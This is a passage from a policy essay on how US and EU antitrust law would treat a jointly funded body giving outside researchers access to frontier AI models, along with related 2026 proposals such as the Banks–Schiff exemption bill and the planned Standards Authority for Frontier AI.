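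James and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking the society whether a device with a delay met the code. The chairman then wrote the society's reply himself, suggesting that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the reply to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. The society later investigated and cleared its officials without discovering that James had helped write the letter. By the time of the trial, Hydrolevel had sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

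The Supreme Court held the society liable for what its volunteers did with its apparent authority, even if they acted only for their employers and the society gained nothing. Its non-profit status was no defence. The Court reasoned that the society was in the best position to stop people from abusing its reputation. An access body that let A's engineer rate the seriousness of a flaw in F's model would take the same risk. It should keep members' staff out of such decisions and let every developer appeal against findings.

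Following the body's own procedures may not be enough either. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), a company wanted the National Fire Protection Association to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its code, which many state and local governments adopted as law. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. They had not broken the association's voting rules, and they argued that they were trying to influence legislation, which the law generally allows competitors to do together. The Court refused to extend that protection to companies that had packed a private body's vote to keep out a competing product.

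The ruling matters for the common scale on which an access body would rank flaws. Suppose the scale treated every open-weight model as unsafe by definition. A developer of such a model could ask who had voted for that rule and what evidence they had considered. The rule might have a sound technical basis, since open-weight models do have risks that hosted ones lack, but votes from five companies that sell hosted models would not prove it. Denying members a vote on research or publication, as proposed earlier, would therefore protect the body in court as well as preserve its scientific independence.

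### The law applied to each feature

No American court has ruled on a body of this kind. The table shows how antitrust law would most likely treat its main features, assuming that its members include most of the leading developers.

| Feature | Likely treatment in the United States | How the body could reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Joint funding | Rule of reason, with low risk | Let an outside accountant collect the revenue figures used to set dues |
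| Common vetting of researchers | Rule of reason, with low risk | Publish the criteria and let each developer admit other researchers itself |
| Shared findings | Low risk once public, higher for private reports on unreleased models | Send each developer its own results and publish the comparison to all at once |
| Common publication terms | Rule of reason, with more risk if members can suppress findings | Fix a short delay in advance and let the body decide what to withhold |
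| Joint refusal to serve a researcher | Possible boycott claim, probably under the rule of reason | Decide on written security grounds, allow an appeal and leave developers free to disagree |
| Member-only benefits | Possible exclusion claim, which grows with the value of the benefit | Admit every qualified developer on the same terms |
| Release conditions tied to results | High risk, and a court might condemn them outright | Let each developer decide alone, or leave the conditions to government |

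To calculate revenue-based dues, the body needs to know what each company earns from AI, which private developers may not publish. If members shared their forecasts while negotiating the formula, the information would help each predict the others' prices. An accountant could instead collect the figures and tell each company only what it owed.

An agreement to withhold information from researchers could be riskier than an agreement to provide it. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), a group of dentists had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, which wanted to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists said that insurers might misread the X-rays and harm patients by refusing to pay. The Supreme Court upheld an order against the dentists because they had jointly withheld something customers wanted without showing any benefit to competition. If five developers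 agreed not to give researchers activations, they would need a convincing security reason. A developer that refused on its own would face much less risk.

Researchers who were refused access could not easily claim that the developers had boycotted a competitor, since most researchers sell no AI models. A commercial evaluator would have a better case. If the body refused to admit a testing company and the body's members then stopped hiring that company for their private tests, the company could argue that its customers had agreed to shut it out. The refusal would be much easier to defend if it covered only the pooled scheme and was made because the company had mishandled another model's weights.

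Release conditions carry the most antitrust risk. If members agreed not to sell any model that failed the body's cyber test, they would be limiting what reaches the market. They could argue that keeping an unsafe product off the market should not count as lost output, but they would first have to persuade a court not to apply the per se rule. AI Central adds that companies that help set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a rival's model passes it. A developer that read the findings and delayed its own model, without first discussing the decision with the other members, would not be making an agreement.

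### Why open membership matters for member-only benefits

An outsider could complain about the same benefits that discourage free-riding. A benefit large enough to make a company contribute, such as one worth more than 0.5 in the worked example, may also be large enough to disadvantage a company without it. Suppose members receive private reports and help with repairs, and F then loses a government contract because its model still has a flaw that the members have fixed in theirs. F would argue that its competitors had jointly denied it a safety service.

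F could have joined, and the *Associated Press* decision supports this distinction. The Supreme Court approved the trial court's refusal to find AP's ban on serving non-members illegal by itself. The trial court had suspended the ban only until AP stopped letting members block their competitors from joining. An access body could likewise reserve its reports for companies that paid, as long as their rivals could join on the same terms. Open membership does not bring back the free-rider problem, because a developer must still pay for the benefit.

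The terms must also be affordable in practice. If the body charged equal dues, E could argue that A and B had chosen a price that kept small rivals out. Dues based on revenue would be easier to defend, and so would helping E pay for its technical connection. The body could still require a minimum level of security, because even a rich developer might be careless with other companies' secrets.

Late joiners are harder to treat fairly. F might wait while others pay to set up the scheme, then join once it works. Charging F for the years it missed would discourage waiting, but it could resemble AP's demand for a share of its income since 1900. A safer fee would cover only what F will use. Suppose five members spent $20 million on a secure system that lasts five years, and F joins after two. The remaining three years are worth $12 million, so F's equal share as the sixth member would be $2 million.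 The body should charge any newcomer the same, whether or not it competes with a founder.

Even with open membership, the body would find it hard to justify giving early warnings of dangerous flaws only to members, because F might still be waiting for a decision on its application when a warning went out. Sending urgent warnings to everyone would therefore strengthen the body's legal position and protect the public.

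### Protection for joint research

Congress has reduced the legal risk for companies that do research together. It passed the first version of what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984, extended it to joint production in 1993 and added protection for standards bodies in 2004. In a 2026 paper defending joint research, the Mercatus Center at George Mason University starts from the problem behind free-riding, which is that companies usually cannot capture the full value of a basic discovery.

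The Act requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason instead of condemning it outright. If the members also notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, anyone who later sues over the notified conduct can recover only actual losses, plus interest and legal costs, instead of three times those losses. The notice must identify the members and describe the venture's aims, and the members must report later changes in membership to keep the protection up to date.

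An access body would probably qualify, at least in part. The Act covers experiments, systematic study, and the collection and analysis of research information. Outside researchers would do most of the work, but the members would jointly organise and pay for it. The body should describe the arrangement fully in its notice, because a notice about "AI safety research" might not cover a common severity rating or a rule for expelling members.

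The Act excludes from its protection exchanges of information about prices, costs, sales or marketing that are not reasonably needed for the research. It also excludes agreements that restrict how members market their own products, and most restrictions on other research that members do by themselves. Promises to withhold a model until it passes the body's tests, or to give researchers access only through the body, would therefore fall outside the safest part of the law. The protection for standards bodies does not extend to the companies that take part in them, so it could help the body more than its members.

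The Act does not exempt a notified venture from antitrust law. A court can still find the venture illegal, and the government can still ask a judge to stop it. Developers also lost some general advice in December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaborations between competitors. Those guidelines included safety zones for projects that were unlikely to cause concern.

### Article 101 and the European guidelines

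EU law would apply to an American access body if its rules affected competition in Europe. Article 101(1) of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that have the "object or effect" of restricting competition. If an agreement is harmful by nature, as the carmakers' was, it restricts competition by object, and the Commission need not prove its effects. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. For A, which has $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $5 billion, more than 300 times its revenue-based dues.

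Article 101(3) allows an otherwise prohibited agreement if the companies can prove that it improves products or technical progress, that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, that its restrictions are indispensable, and that it does not eliminate competition. Hua and Belfield compare this to the American rule of reason. They cite a 1994 decision in which the Commission accepted a joint venture between the glassmakers Asahi and Saint-Gobain, partly because the new car glass would make driving safer. Safety helped in that case because the companies were creating a better product. It would be harder to prove that withholding a model had benefited consumers, since nobody could observe the harm it prevented.

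Hua and Belfield examined fourteen kinds of cooperation between AI companies, of which third-party auditing is the closest to a joint access body. They conclude that competing developers may legitimately fund an auditor if it works independently of them, is open to every AI developer or at least has fair membership rules, and shares one developer's sensitive information with another only after combining or anonymising the data. They consider this safer under antitrust law than letting companies inspect each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, because a company that can use an independent auditor will struggle to show that it needed a competitor to do the inspection.

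Hua and Belfield say that a standards process which explicitly excluded new companies, or companies active in certain countries, would clearly discriminate. On that view, an access body open only to American developers would be hard to defend. An access body could set security requirements that a Chinese company might fail, but it would have to apply them to every company. It would not have to admit every company that asked. Hua and Belfield cite a 1987 decision on X/Open, a group of computer companies, in which the Commission accepted limits on membership because a larger group would have been difficult to manage.

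A less convincing argument is that two of the Article 101(3) conditions should be met as long as some competitors remain outside a monitoring system. This could make a body that every developer joined look suspicious, although full membership would be best for research. Developers that all submit to the same independent tests can still compete on price, quality and release dates, so universal membership should not be treated as eliminating competition. The danger to competition would come from what the members agreed to do with the test results.

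Their article appeared a few months before the carmaker decision and two years before the Commission revised its guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The 2023 guidelines support much of their advice. Under the guidelines, companies may break the law merely by exchanging certain kinds of information, including future product characteristics that matter to consumers. The guidelines also recommend independent trustees and "clean teams", small groups that handle sensitive data and take no part in commercial decisions. Voluntary standards usually fall outside Article 101(1) if every affected company can take part, the procedure is transparent and outsiders can use the result on fair terms.

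A separate EU regulation exempts many joint research agreements in advance, but only if competitors' combined market share is no more than 25%. The leading AI developers would probably exceed that in at least some markets, though they could still argue that their agreement was lawful on its own facts. The guidelines also include a new chapter on sustainability agreements, which treats some open standards with social or environmental aims favourably. The chapter was not written for AI safety, so a body that relied on it would be making an untested legal argument.

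### Is Project Glasswing an illegal combination?

In April 2026, Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that Anthropic's Project Glasswing might break Section 1. Anthropic had decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was unusually good at finding ways to attack software, and instead gave access to more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the security firm CrowdStrike. The companies could use the model only to find and repair weaknesses in important systems, and they would share information and good practice with each other.

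Singh warns that the companies might learn enough from each other to align their behaviour in the market. They might also be jointly refusing to deal with outsiders, which she says a court could condemn outright. For example, Google could use the model to secure its browser while rival browser makers waited, and CrowdStrike could gain an advantage over smaller security firms. OpenAI and Meta were not members, and Singh says it was unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure. She also suspects that AI companies exaggerate danger to justify restricting access, as some critics thought OpenAI did with GPT-2.

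The best reply to Singh is that Anthropic may have acted alone. Section 1 applies only to agreements, and a company can generally choose its own customers. Singh describes the exclusion of outsiders as a collective decision, but she does not show that Google or CrowdStrike had any say in whom Anthropic admitted. In *Associated Press*, by contrast, the newspapers had agreed to rules that let members block their rivals. If Anthropic only gave 40 companies the same terms, a court would probably treat these as 40 separate supply contracts. Evidence that a partner had asked Anthropic to keep a competitor out would make Singh's case much stronger.

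Even if the companies did act together, a court applying *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* would be unlikely to find their conduct automatically illegal unless they had market power or exclusive access to something their rivals needed. Singh has a reasonable answer, because a model that finds thousands of unknown flaws might give them that kind of access. A court would ask how long the advantage lasted and whether other models could do the same work. It would also have to consider that outsiders benefit when a partner repairs widely used software.

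Lawfare, a site on law and national security, makes the opposite complaint about antitrust law in general, that fear of an investigation keeps developers from useful safety cooperation. That is a good reason to make the rules clearer, but it does not answer Singh's claim about unequal access. AI Central repeats her argument and adds that a court could object to a joint safety arrangement without finding the safety concern insincere. Singh wants Anthropic to seek the Justice Department's view in advance through a business review letter, not to end the project. The letter could limit how long the partners keep exclusive access and what they may share.

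An access body would be easier to defend than Glasswing in one way, since its purpose would be to let more people examine the models and publish their findings. But it would more clearly be an agreement between competitors, because rival developers would write its rules together. Its private reports would also give members some of the head start that worries Singh. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic received details of a new attack and a smaller developer did not, they could not argue that a single supplier had decided who received them.

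## Whether developers need an antitrust exemption

An access body could avoid many of these arguments if Congress exempted joint safety work from antitrust law. The idea drew public dispute in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", or develop more powerful models slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rival developers could coordinate on safety measures. PYMNTS reported that some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies questioned whether this would strengthen the largest developers. Most of the dispute concerned agreements to slow development, which an access body does not need.

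### The dispute of 2026

Leading developers took different positions on an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not think they needed a waiver to do so, according to Asianet Newsable, which cites Bloomberg. Google supports a bill that would create an exemption, according to Senator Banks's office in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026). These positions may differ less than they appear to, because Lehane was speaking only of the current talks. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

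That phrase comes from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whom Mondaq quotes as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". In business slang, a moat is anything that protects a company from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both stricter safety rules and permission to agree on limits to development.

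Ferguson's objection is strong against an exemption that covers membership decisions. If A and B could reject F without fear of a lawsuit, the access body could shield them from competition, especially once hospitals and governments required membership. The objection is much weaker against a body that any qualified developer can join and whose researchers publish the members' failures.

Two former officials also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, argued that existing laws could deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that AI companies did not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law did not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Kanter is right that a company can make its own model safer without a rival's help, but it cannot by itself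 let researchers compare five companies' models or find out that a rival's model has the same flaw. His view that the law already allows such work is more helpful to an access body, though he no longer decides whom the government sues, and a company may spend a lot defending a lawsuit even if it wins.

Stanley Woodward, who now runs the antitrust division, also suggested that existing law was sufficient. He promised a meeting to anyone at a frontier laboratory who had a concern.

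The most detailed argument for a new law is Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors advised the sponsors of the bill that Google supports. It argues that company lawyers cannot quickly tell engineers whether they may contact a rival about a new threat. It quotes a 2024 prediction by the Institute for Law & AI that cautious lawyers would block most contact between ordinary employees of competing developers. Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress that Forum members had been cautious even in discussing how to detect "distillation", the copying of a model by training another on its outputs, and had not discussed how to counter it.

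*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also warns that fear of antitrust action may prevent useful cooperation, including joint testing and pooled resources. But Just Security's examples mostly involve urgent or informal contact, or agreements to limit access to new models. According to Just Security, the notification procedure for joint research is rarely available because such work often has no formal contract, and official advice takes too long in an emergency. An access body would need a formal contract anyway, and its founders could wait several months for advice. Once it was running, A's engineers would answer the body's questions and seldom need to call B's.

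### Policy statements, review letters and exemptions

The weakest form of protection is a policy statement, in which the agencies explain how they intend to apply existing law. The Justice Department and the FTC issued one in April 2014 because some companies, on their lawyers' advice, were reluctant to share information about cyberattacks with competitors. The agencies said that antitrust law was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They meant technical details, such as the signs of an attack, not prices, output or business plans.

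The agencies could issue a similar statement that AI developers may fund independent tests and receive reports on their own models. Courts might find it persuasive, but it would not stop a state or a private company from suing. The agencies could also withdraw it, as they did in December 2024 with their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. They have since asked for public comments on a replacement. RAND, the Mercatus Center and several other organisations urged them to give guidance on AI security, and in September 2026 the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety.

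Before carrying out a plan, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The founders of an access body would have to disclose its membership rules, dues, publication terms and safeguards for confidential results. The department normally publishes the request and its answer, so researchers and small developers could read the terms. The letter would apply only to the plan described, and the department could later change its position. The letter would not bind courts, states or private plaintiffs.

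This procedure suits an access body better than a team responding to an attack, because the body's rules would change little from year to year. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* similarly argues that existing procedures leave developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

The strongest protection is an exemption, which only Congress can create. For example, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange certain information about cyber threats, or help each other deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. The exemption applies to suits by private plaintiffs as well as the government. Just Security says the Act may not have changed much about what companies could legally do, but it gave them far more certainty.

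The 2015 Act would help an access body only a little. Members could use it to warn each other about an attempt to break into the body's servers, but not to share a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The Act is also temporary, and it lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress renewed it for a short period. Roll Call reports that political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long-term renewal. A draft AI bill supported by Representative Lori Trahan would extend the Act through fiscal year 2035. Until Congress passes a long-term renewal, companies have to check that the Act is in force before relying on it.

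### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 to create a similar exemption for AI. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six risks:

- theft, copying or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, where it seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
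- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that its developers or other responsible people can no longer properly oversee or shut down
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- unauthorised access that creates one of these dangers or benefits one of the four countries.

Developers could share information, software, hardware, data, staff and other resources to identify, test for or reduce these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, training, testing or use of AI, provided they first told the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

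Banks's office calls this a "safe harbor", while Senator Schiff's office (2026) calls it a "targeted affirmative defense". Schiff's term is more precise because a developer accused of breaking antitrust law would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and exclusively for a permitted security purpose. Under the bill's definition of "exclusively", only an insubstantial part of the activity could serve another purpose. A developer that received information would also need internal controls on how it used the information. Even if a developer met all these conditions, the Justice Department could still ask a court to stop conduct that was likely to increase the listed risks overall.

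The bill would limit officials more than an earlier version did. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta proposed in the U.S. House in June, required notice of delays to both the Justice Department and the FTC. Either agency could have removed the protection by finding that developers were unreasonably restricting competition. The July bill gives the FTC no such role, so Ferguson's successors could not end the exemption by deciding that it had come to protect incumbents from competition.

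Congress may pass the exemption as part of its annual defence bill. Schiff and Banks filed an amendment to the Senate's version on 13 July, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The amendment's timing and sponsors suggest that it was this proposal. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. Bloomberg reported, from one unnamed source, that the Banks–Schiff proposal had become part of the bill. Neither report establishes that the exemption will be in the final law.

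On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a late push to add chip export restrictions to the defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating. The exemption's fate was therefore unclear. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, but the proposal has sponsors from both parties, so it could survive the change of control.

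### Would the bill cover outside researchers?

The bill protects exchanges between "non-Federal entities", a term it takes from the 2015 Act. The term covers individuals, companies, non-profits and state bodies, so it should include university researchers and an independent access body. It excludes foreign governments, and so probably the UK AI Security Institute. Whether a project qualified would depend mainly on its subject and on how the participants used the results.

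| What the access body does | Would the bill protect it? |
|---|---|
| Supplies models, credits and staff for research on cyberattacks or biological weapons | Probably, because the bill counts these as assistance |
| Supports research on bias or poor medical advice | Probably not, because neither is a listed risk |
| Publishes a comparison of members' models | Unclear, because helping customers choose may be another purpose |
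| Rejects or expels a developer | Probably not, because the rules on assistance do not permit boycotts |
| Makes releases depend on test results | Possibly, if members notify the Justice Department and act only to reduce a listed risk |

The project on long conversations would have a good chance of qualifying because it tests whether models help people break into networks, but a project on whether chatbots flatter their users would not. The body could run a separate programme for the listed risks, with its own budget and records, but that would add administrative work to a scheme meant to reduce it. A member might also lose its protection by using the results for a commercial purpose, for example if B advertised that its model had done better than A's.

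The bill's exemption would probably not stop a lawsuit by a developer that the access body had rejected or expelled, even though such a developer would have one of the strongest reasons to sue. The body would still need open membership and fair procedures, which already reduce its risk under existing law.

The bill might help developers keep researchers out, because its rules on delays also cover agreements to limit testing, evaluation or use. If five developers agreed not to give outsiders any model without safeguards, they could try to defend the agreement under those rules by arguing that such a model could help someone build a cyberweapon. They would have to prove that security was their only purpose, and the Justice Department could object. But the bill would keep their notice to the department secret, so researchers might never learn why all five had refused them access. Congress could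 prevent this by stating that the exemption does not cover joint restrictions on independent research.

The bill would not require any developer to open a model to anyone. Researchers would still need permission to break terms of service, and the exemption would not protect them from anti-hacking laws. European regulators could still apply their own competition law to the access body's members.

### How much legal risk explains

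Developers set up both the AI Safety Fund and the Frontier Model Forum without an exemption. The withdrawal of the agencies' guidelines cannot be the main reason developers have not created an access body, because they did not create one in the 14 months between the fund's launch and the withdrawal. The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025, three months after the withdrawal. But they had negotiated much of it earlier, so the withdrawal may still have made new projects harder to start.

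The law probably does slow cooperation. That agreement took about a year to negotiate, and an access body would raise harder questions about admissions and comparisons between products. Small developers would be least able to bear the cost of answering them. E may not employ an antitrust lawyer, and the risk of triple damages could be enough to keep it from joining. Greater legal certainty might therefore do more to get small developers to join an access body than to persuade large ones to start it.

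A developer could give up control over access without an agreement with a rival. Developer A could let an independent board choose which researchers receive a version of its model without safeguards, while its rival B makes its own decision. A would have little antitrust reason to refuse. Yet when developers grant deeper access under separate agreements, they still choose the evaluators themselves. Security, cost and the fear of embarrassing findings explain this better than the risk of an antitrust lawsuit.

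An exemption would not remove the incentive to free-ride either. In the worked example, a developer gained 0.5 by leaving the others to pay. Suppose lawyers' fees and the risk of lawsuits raise the cost of contributing from 1 to 1.1, so that a developer gains 0.6 by staying out. An exemption that eliminated these legal costs would reduce the gain to 0.5, and the developer would still do better by not contributing.

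Developers that blame antitrust law for the lack of a shared access body could test that explanation at little expense by drafting a plan for one and asking the Justice Department for a business review letter. If the department raised no objection and the developers still did not go ahead, antitrust law would no longer be a convincing reason for their inaction.

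## Which developers would join a joint body now

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic started planning a joint body without waiting for an antitrust exemption. Reports in September 2026 described their plan for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, an industry organisation that would set safety standards for the most capable models. The plan is the best sign so far of which developers would pay for a shared effort, although it is for setting standards rather than giving researchers access.

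### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The model for a joint body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a watchdog that American brokerage firms fund and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises. A writer for Lawfare proposed a similar arrangement for AI in April 2026, and Google included one in its policy framework in June. In July, Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led version in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

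Under Demis Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next* reports that sharing would later become compulsory. Hassabis expected the body to be expensive because it would need excellent engineers and a lot of computing power, and he expected industry to pay most of the bill. He told Axios that the heads of the other major laboratories broadly agreed, and that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

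Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The plan then stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

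OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea for a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Most of what is known about the plan comes from The Information's unnamed sources. As of 4 December 2026, the body was not publicly known to have launched.

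According to 李's account of that report, the Standards Authority would support outside testing of models before deployment and write rules for reporting safety incidents. It would also specify how developers should keep the voluntary promises they have made, and decide who is qualified to audit them. The planners had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models, but some planners doubted it had the resources to keep up.

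Membership was also unsettled. The authority would decide which models needed evaluation, and the planners did not expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models. Those developers could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

The plan copies FINRA's funding but leaves out what makes FINRA work. Firms that sell securities to the American public generally have to belong to FINRA by law, and FINRA can fine them or bar them from the business. The planners have not said what the Standards Authority could do to a developer that ignored it, and without a law behind it, that developer could go on selling its models. Three companies would therefore be paying for standards that any rival could read and use. (The worked example also had a stable coalition of three, but only because of the numbers chosen for it.)

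The founders may still think the cost worthwhile because they would help write the rules. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could gain far more from influencing the definition of a frontier model than from a private report on its own model's failures. An independent access body could not offer its funders that influence, so the three companies' interest in the Standards Authority is only weak evidence that they would also pay for outside researchers.

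### Auditors and researchers

None of the reported functions would give independent researchers access. An auditor checks whether a developer has met a standard, whereas the invented team from three universities wants to answer its own question and publish the result. Under the reported plan, the team would have to qualify as an auditor and then hope a developer hired it to study long conversations.

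The founders also disagree about auditors. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five developers. Anthropic's framework includes random assignment of assessors, which would stop a developer from picking a lenient one. Google prefers annual audits by established audit firms, which would first check whether a company had followed its own stated process, so a company with weak procedures could pass that check. Neither proposal lets outside assessors choose which question to investigate.

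The Standards Authority could still make an access body easier to set up. If it certified evaluators, developers might accept the certificate instead of vetting each research team again. It could also write researcher access into its standards, for example by requiring members to open their models to projects that an independent board has approved. Hassabis's 30-day period before release would roughly match the EU code's 20 business days, but only if developers used all of it.

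The Frontier Model Forum would be the easier place to start, because it already has six members, a research fund and an information exchange. The Standards Authority might be more independent, because the Forum's board is made up of its members' representatives. The planners' list of possible leaders included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, was a candidate for scientific adviser. But the planners had not approached everyone on the list, and a well-known chair can do little if the founders control the budget.

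A standards body also has a conflict of interest that the Forum mostly avoids. If researchers showed that a model had passed the authority's tests and was still dangerous, they would embarrass the authority as well as the developer. An access body with its own board could use the authority's certificates and the Forum's contacts without reporting to either. But it would be a third organisation, and one person who had worked with the Forum already doubted the need for a second. According to 李, this person said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new body.

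### The White House accord and the Paris call

The three planners and some of their critics have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a looser agreement that followed a meeting on 29 September and has no formal enforcement. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board.

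On 3 December, officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its own auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have held a first meeting of the board committee. These dates make the accord easier to check than most voluntary promises, but the reported terms do not give researchers access or oblige one signatory to pay for anything that another uses.

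The Paris call for AI safety and security, announced on 9 November, comes closer to what researchers need. According to BetaKit, its signatories promise to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and follow common technical standards. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that evaluations should cover misuse and loss of control, and that non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. Researchers could use this directory, but so could developers that had contributed nothing to it. The French presidency set no timetable or penalties. The promise of "some" independent testing is also vague, and could cover the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic already have.

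| Company | Planning the Standards Authority? | Signed the White House accord? | Signed the Paris call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Not when announced |
| Meta | No, and not expected in the first evaluations | Yes | Not when announced |
| SpaceXAI | No reported role | Yes, through SpaceX | Not named in reports |
| Nvidia | No reported role | Yes | Not named in reports |
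| Microsoft | No reported role | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No, and its chief executive criticises the leading laboratories | No | Yes |
| Mistral | No reported role | No | Yes |

(BetaKit counts ten companies behind the Paris call and Libnanews seven, and neither names them all.)

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in all three columns. They would be the most likely first members of an access body, and Google would probably be the third. Google's absence from the Paris call is weak evidence that it is unwilling to cooperate, since it supported a joint body before the other two were reported to be planning one. It may prefer standards led from Washington, though Hassabis has since endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

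### Why the others might stay out

Meta mostly disagrees with the aim. Pielemeier and colleagues report that in his essay *The Future Is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg rejects review before release, arguing that even a month's delay could lose the United States its lead, and does not mention outside audits. He also argues that developers already have strong reasons of their own to move at a safe pace, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He does offer the government access to partly trained models during training, along with technical staff to explain them. Few outside testers see a model so early. Meta might therefore accept an access body that studied models without delaying their release, as the invented project would.

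The accord complicates this, because Meta has now agreed to hire an outside auditor. Meta may accept outside checks when it controls them, or it may have signed because the president asked.

Nvidia's absence also looks like disagreement, but about a different matter. Huang said in September that predictions of AI destroying humanity had no scientific basis and were irresponsible. Nvidia earns most of its money by selling chips to AI developers, so a slowdown in training would hurt it more directly than a published jailbreak. Nvidia is also leading the plans for a wider exchange of AI incident reports. Huang could oppose a new regulator and still pay for shared research, particularly if the research did not rank Nvidia's own models.

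Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which many reports still call xAI, has probably not been invited to join. Musk supported Dario Amodei's call for slower development and suggested that competing laboratories test each other's models before release. That would expose a model to the people best placed to copy it. A company willing to take that risk should find university researchers less threatening, though under Musk's suggestion outsiders would see only the published results. SpaceXAI is not in the Forum either, so an access body hosted there would have to recruit it separately.

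Microsoft seems to want governments in charge. In 2023 it proposed a new regulator that would license powerful models. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in late 2026 that there was no way forward without regulation. Coates's *UK best placed to lead on global AI safety rules* reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, believes Britain is in the best position to develop safety standards because of its AI Security Institute. This doesn't suggest that Microsoft would refuse to join an industry body. It helped found the Forum and the AI Safety Fund, and it may be absent from the Standards Authority only because three companies found it easier to start without a fourth.

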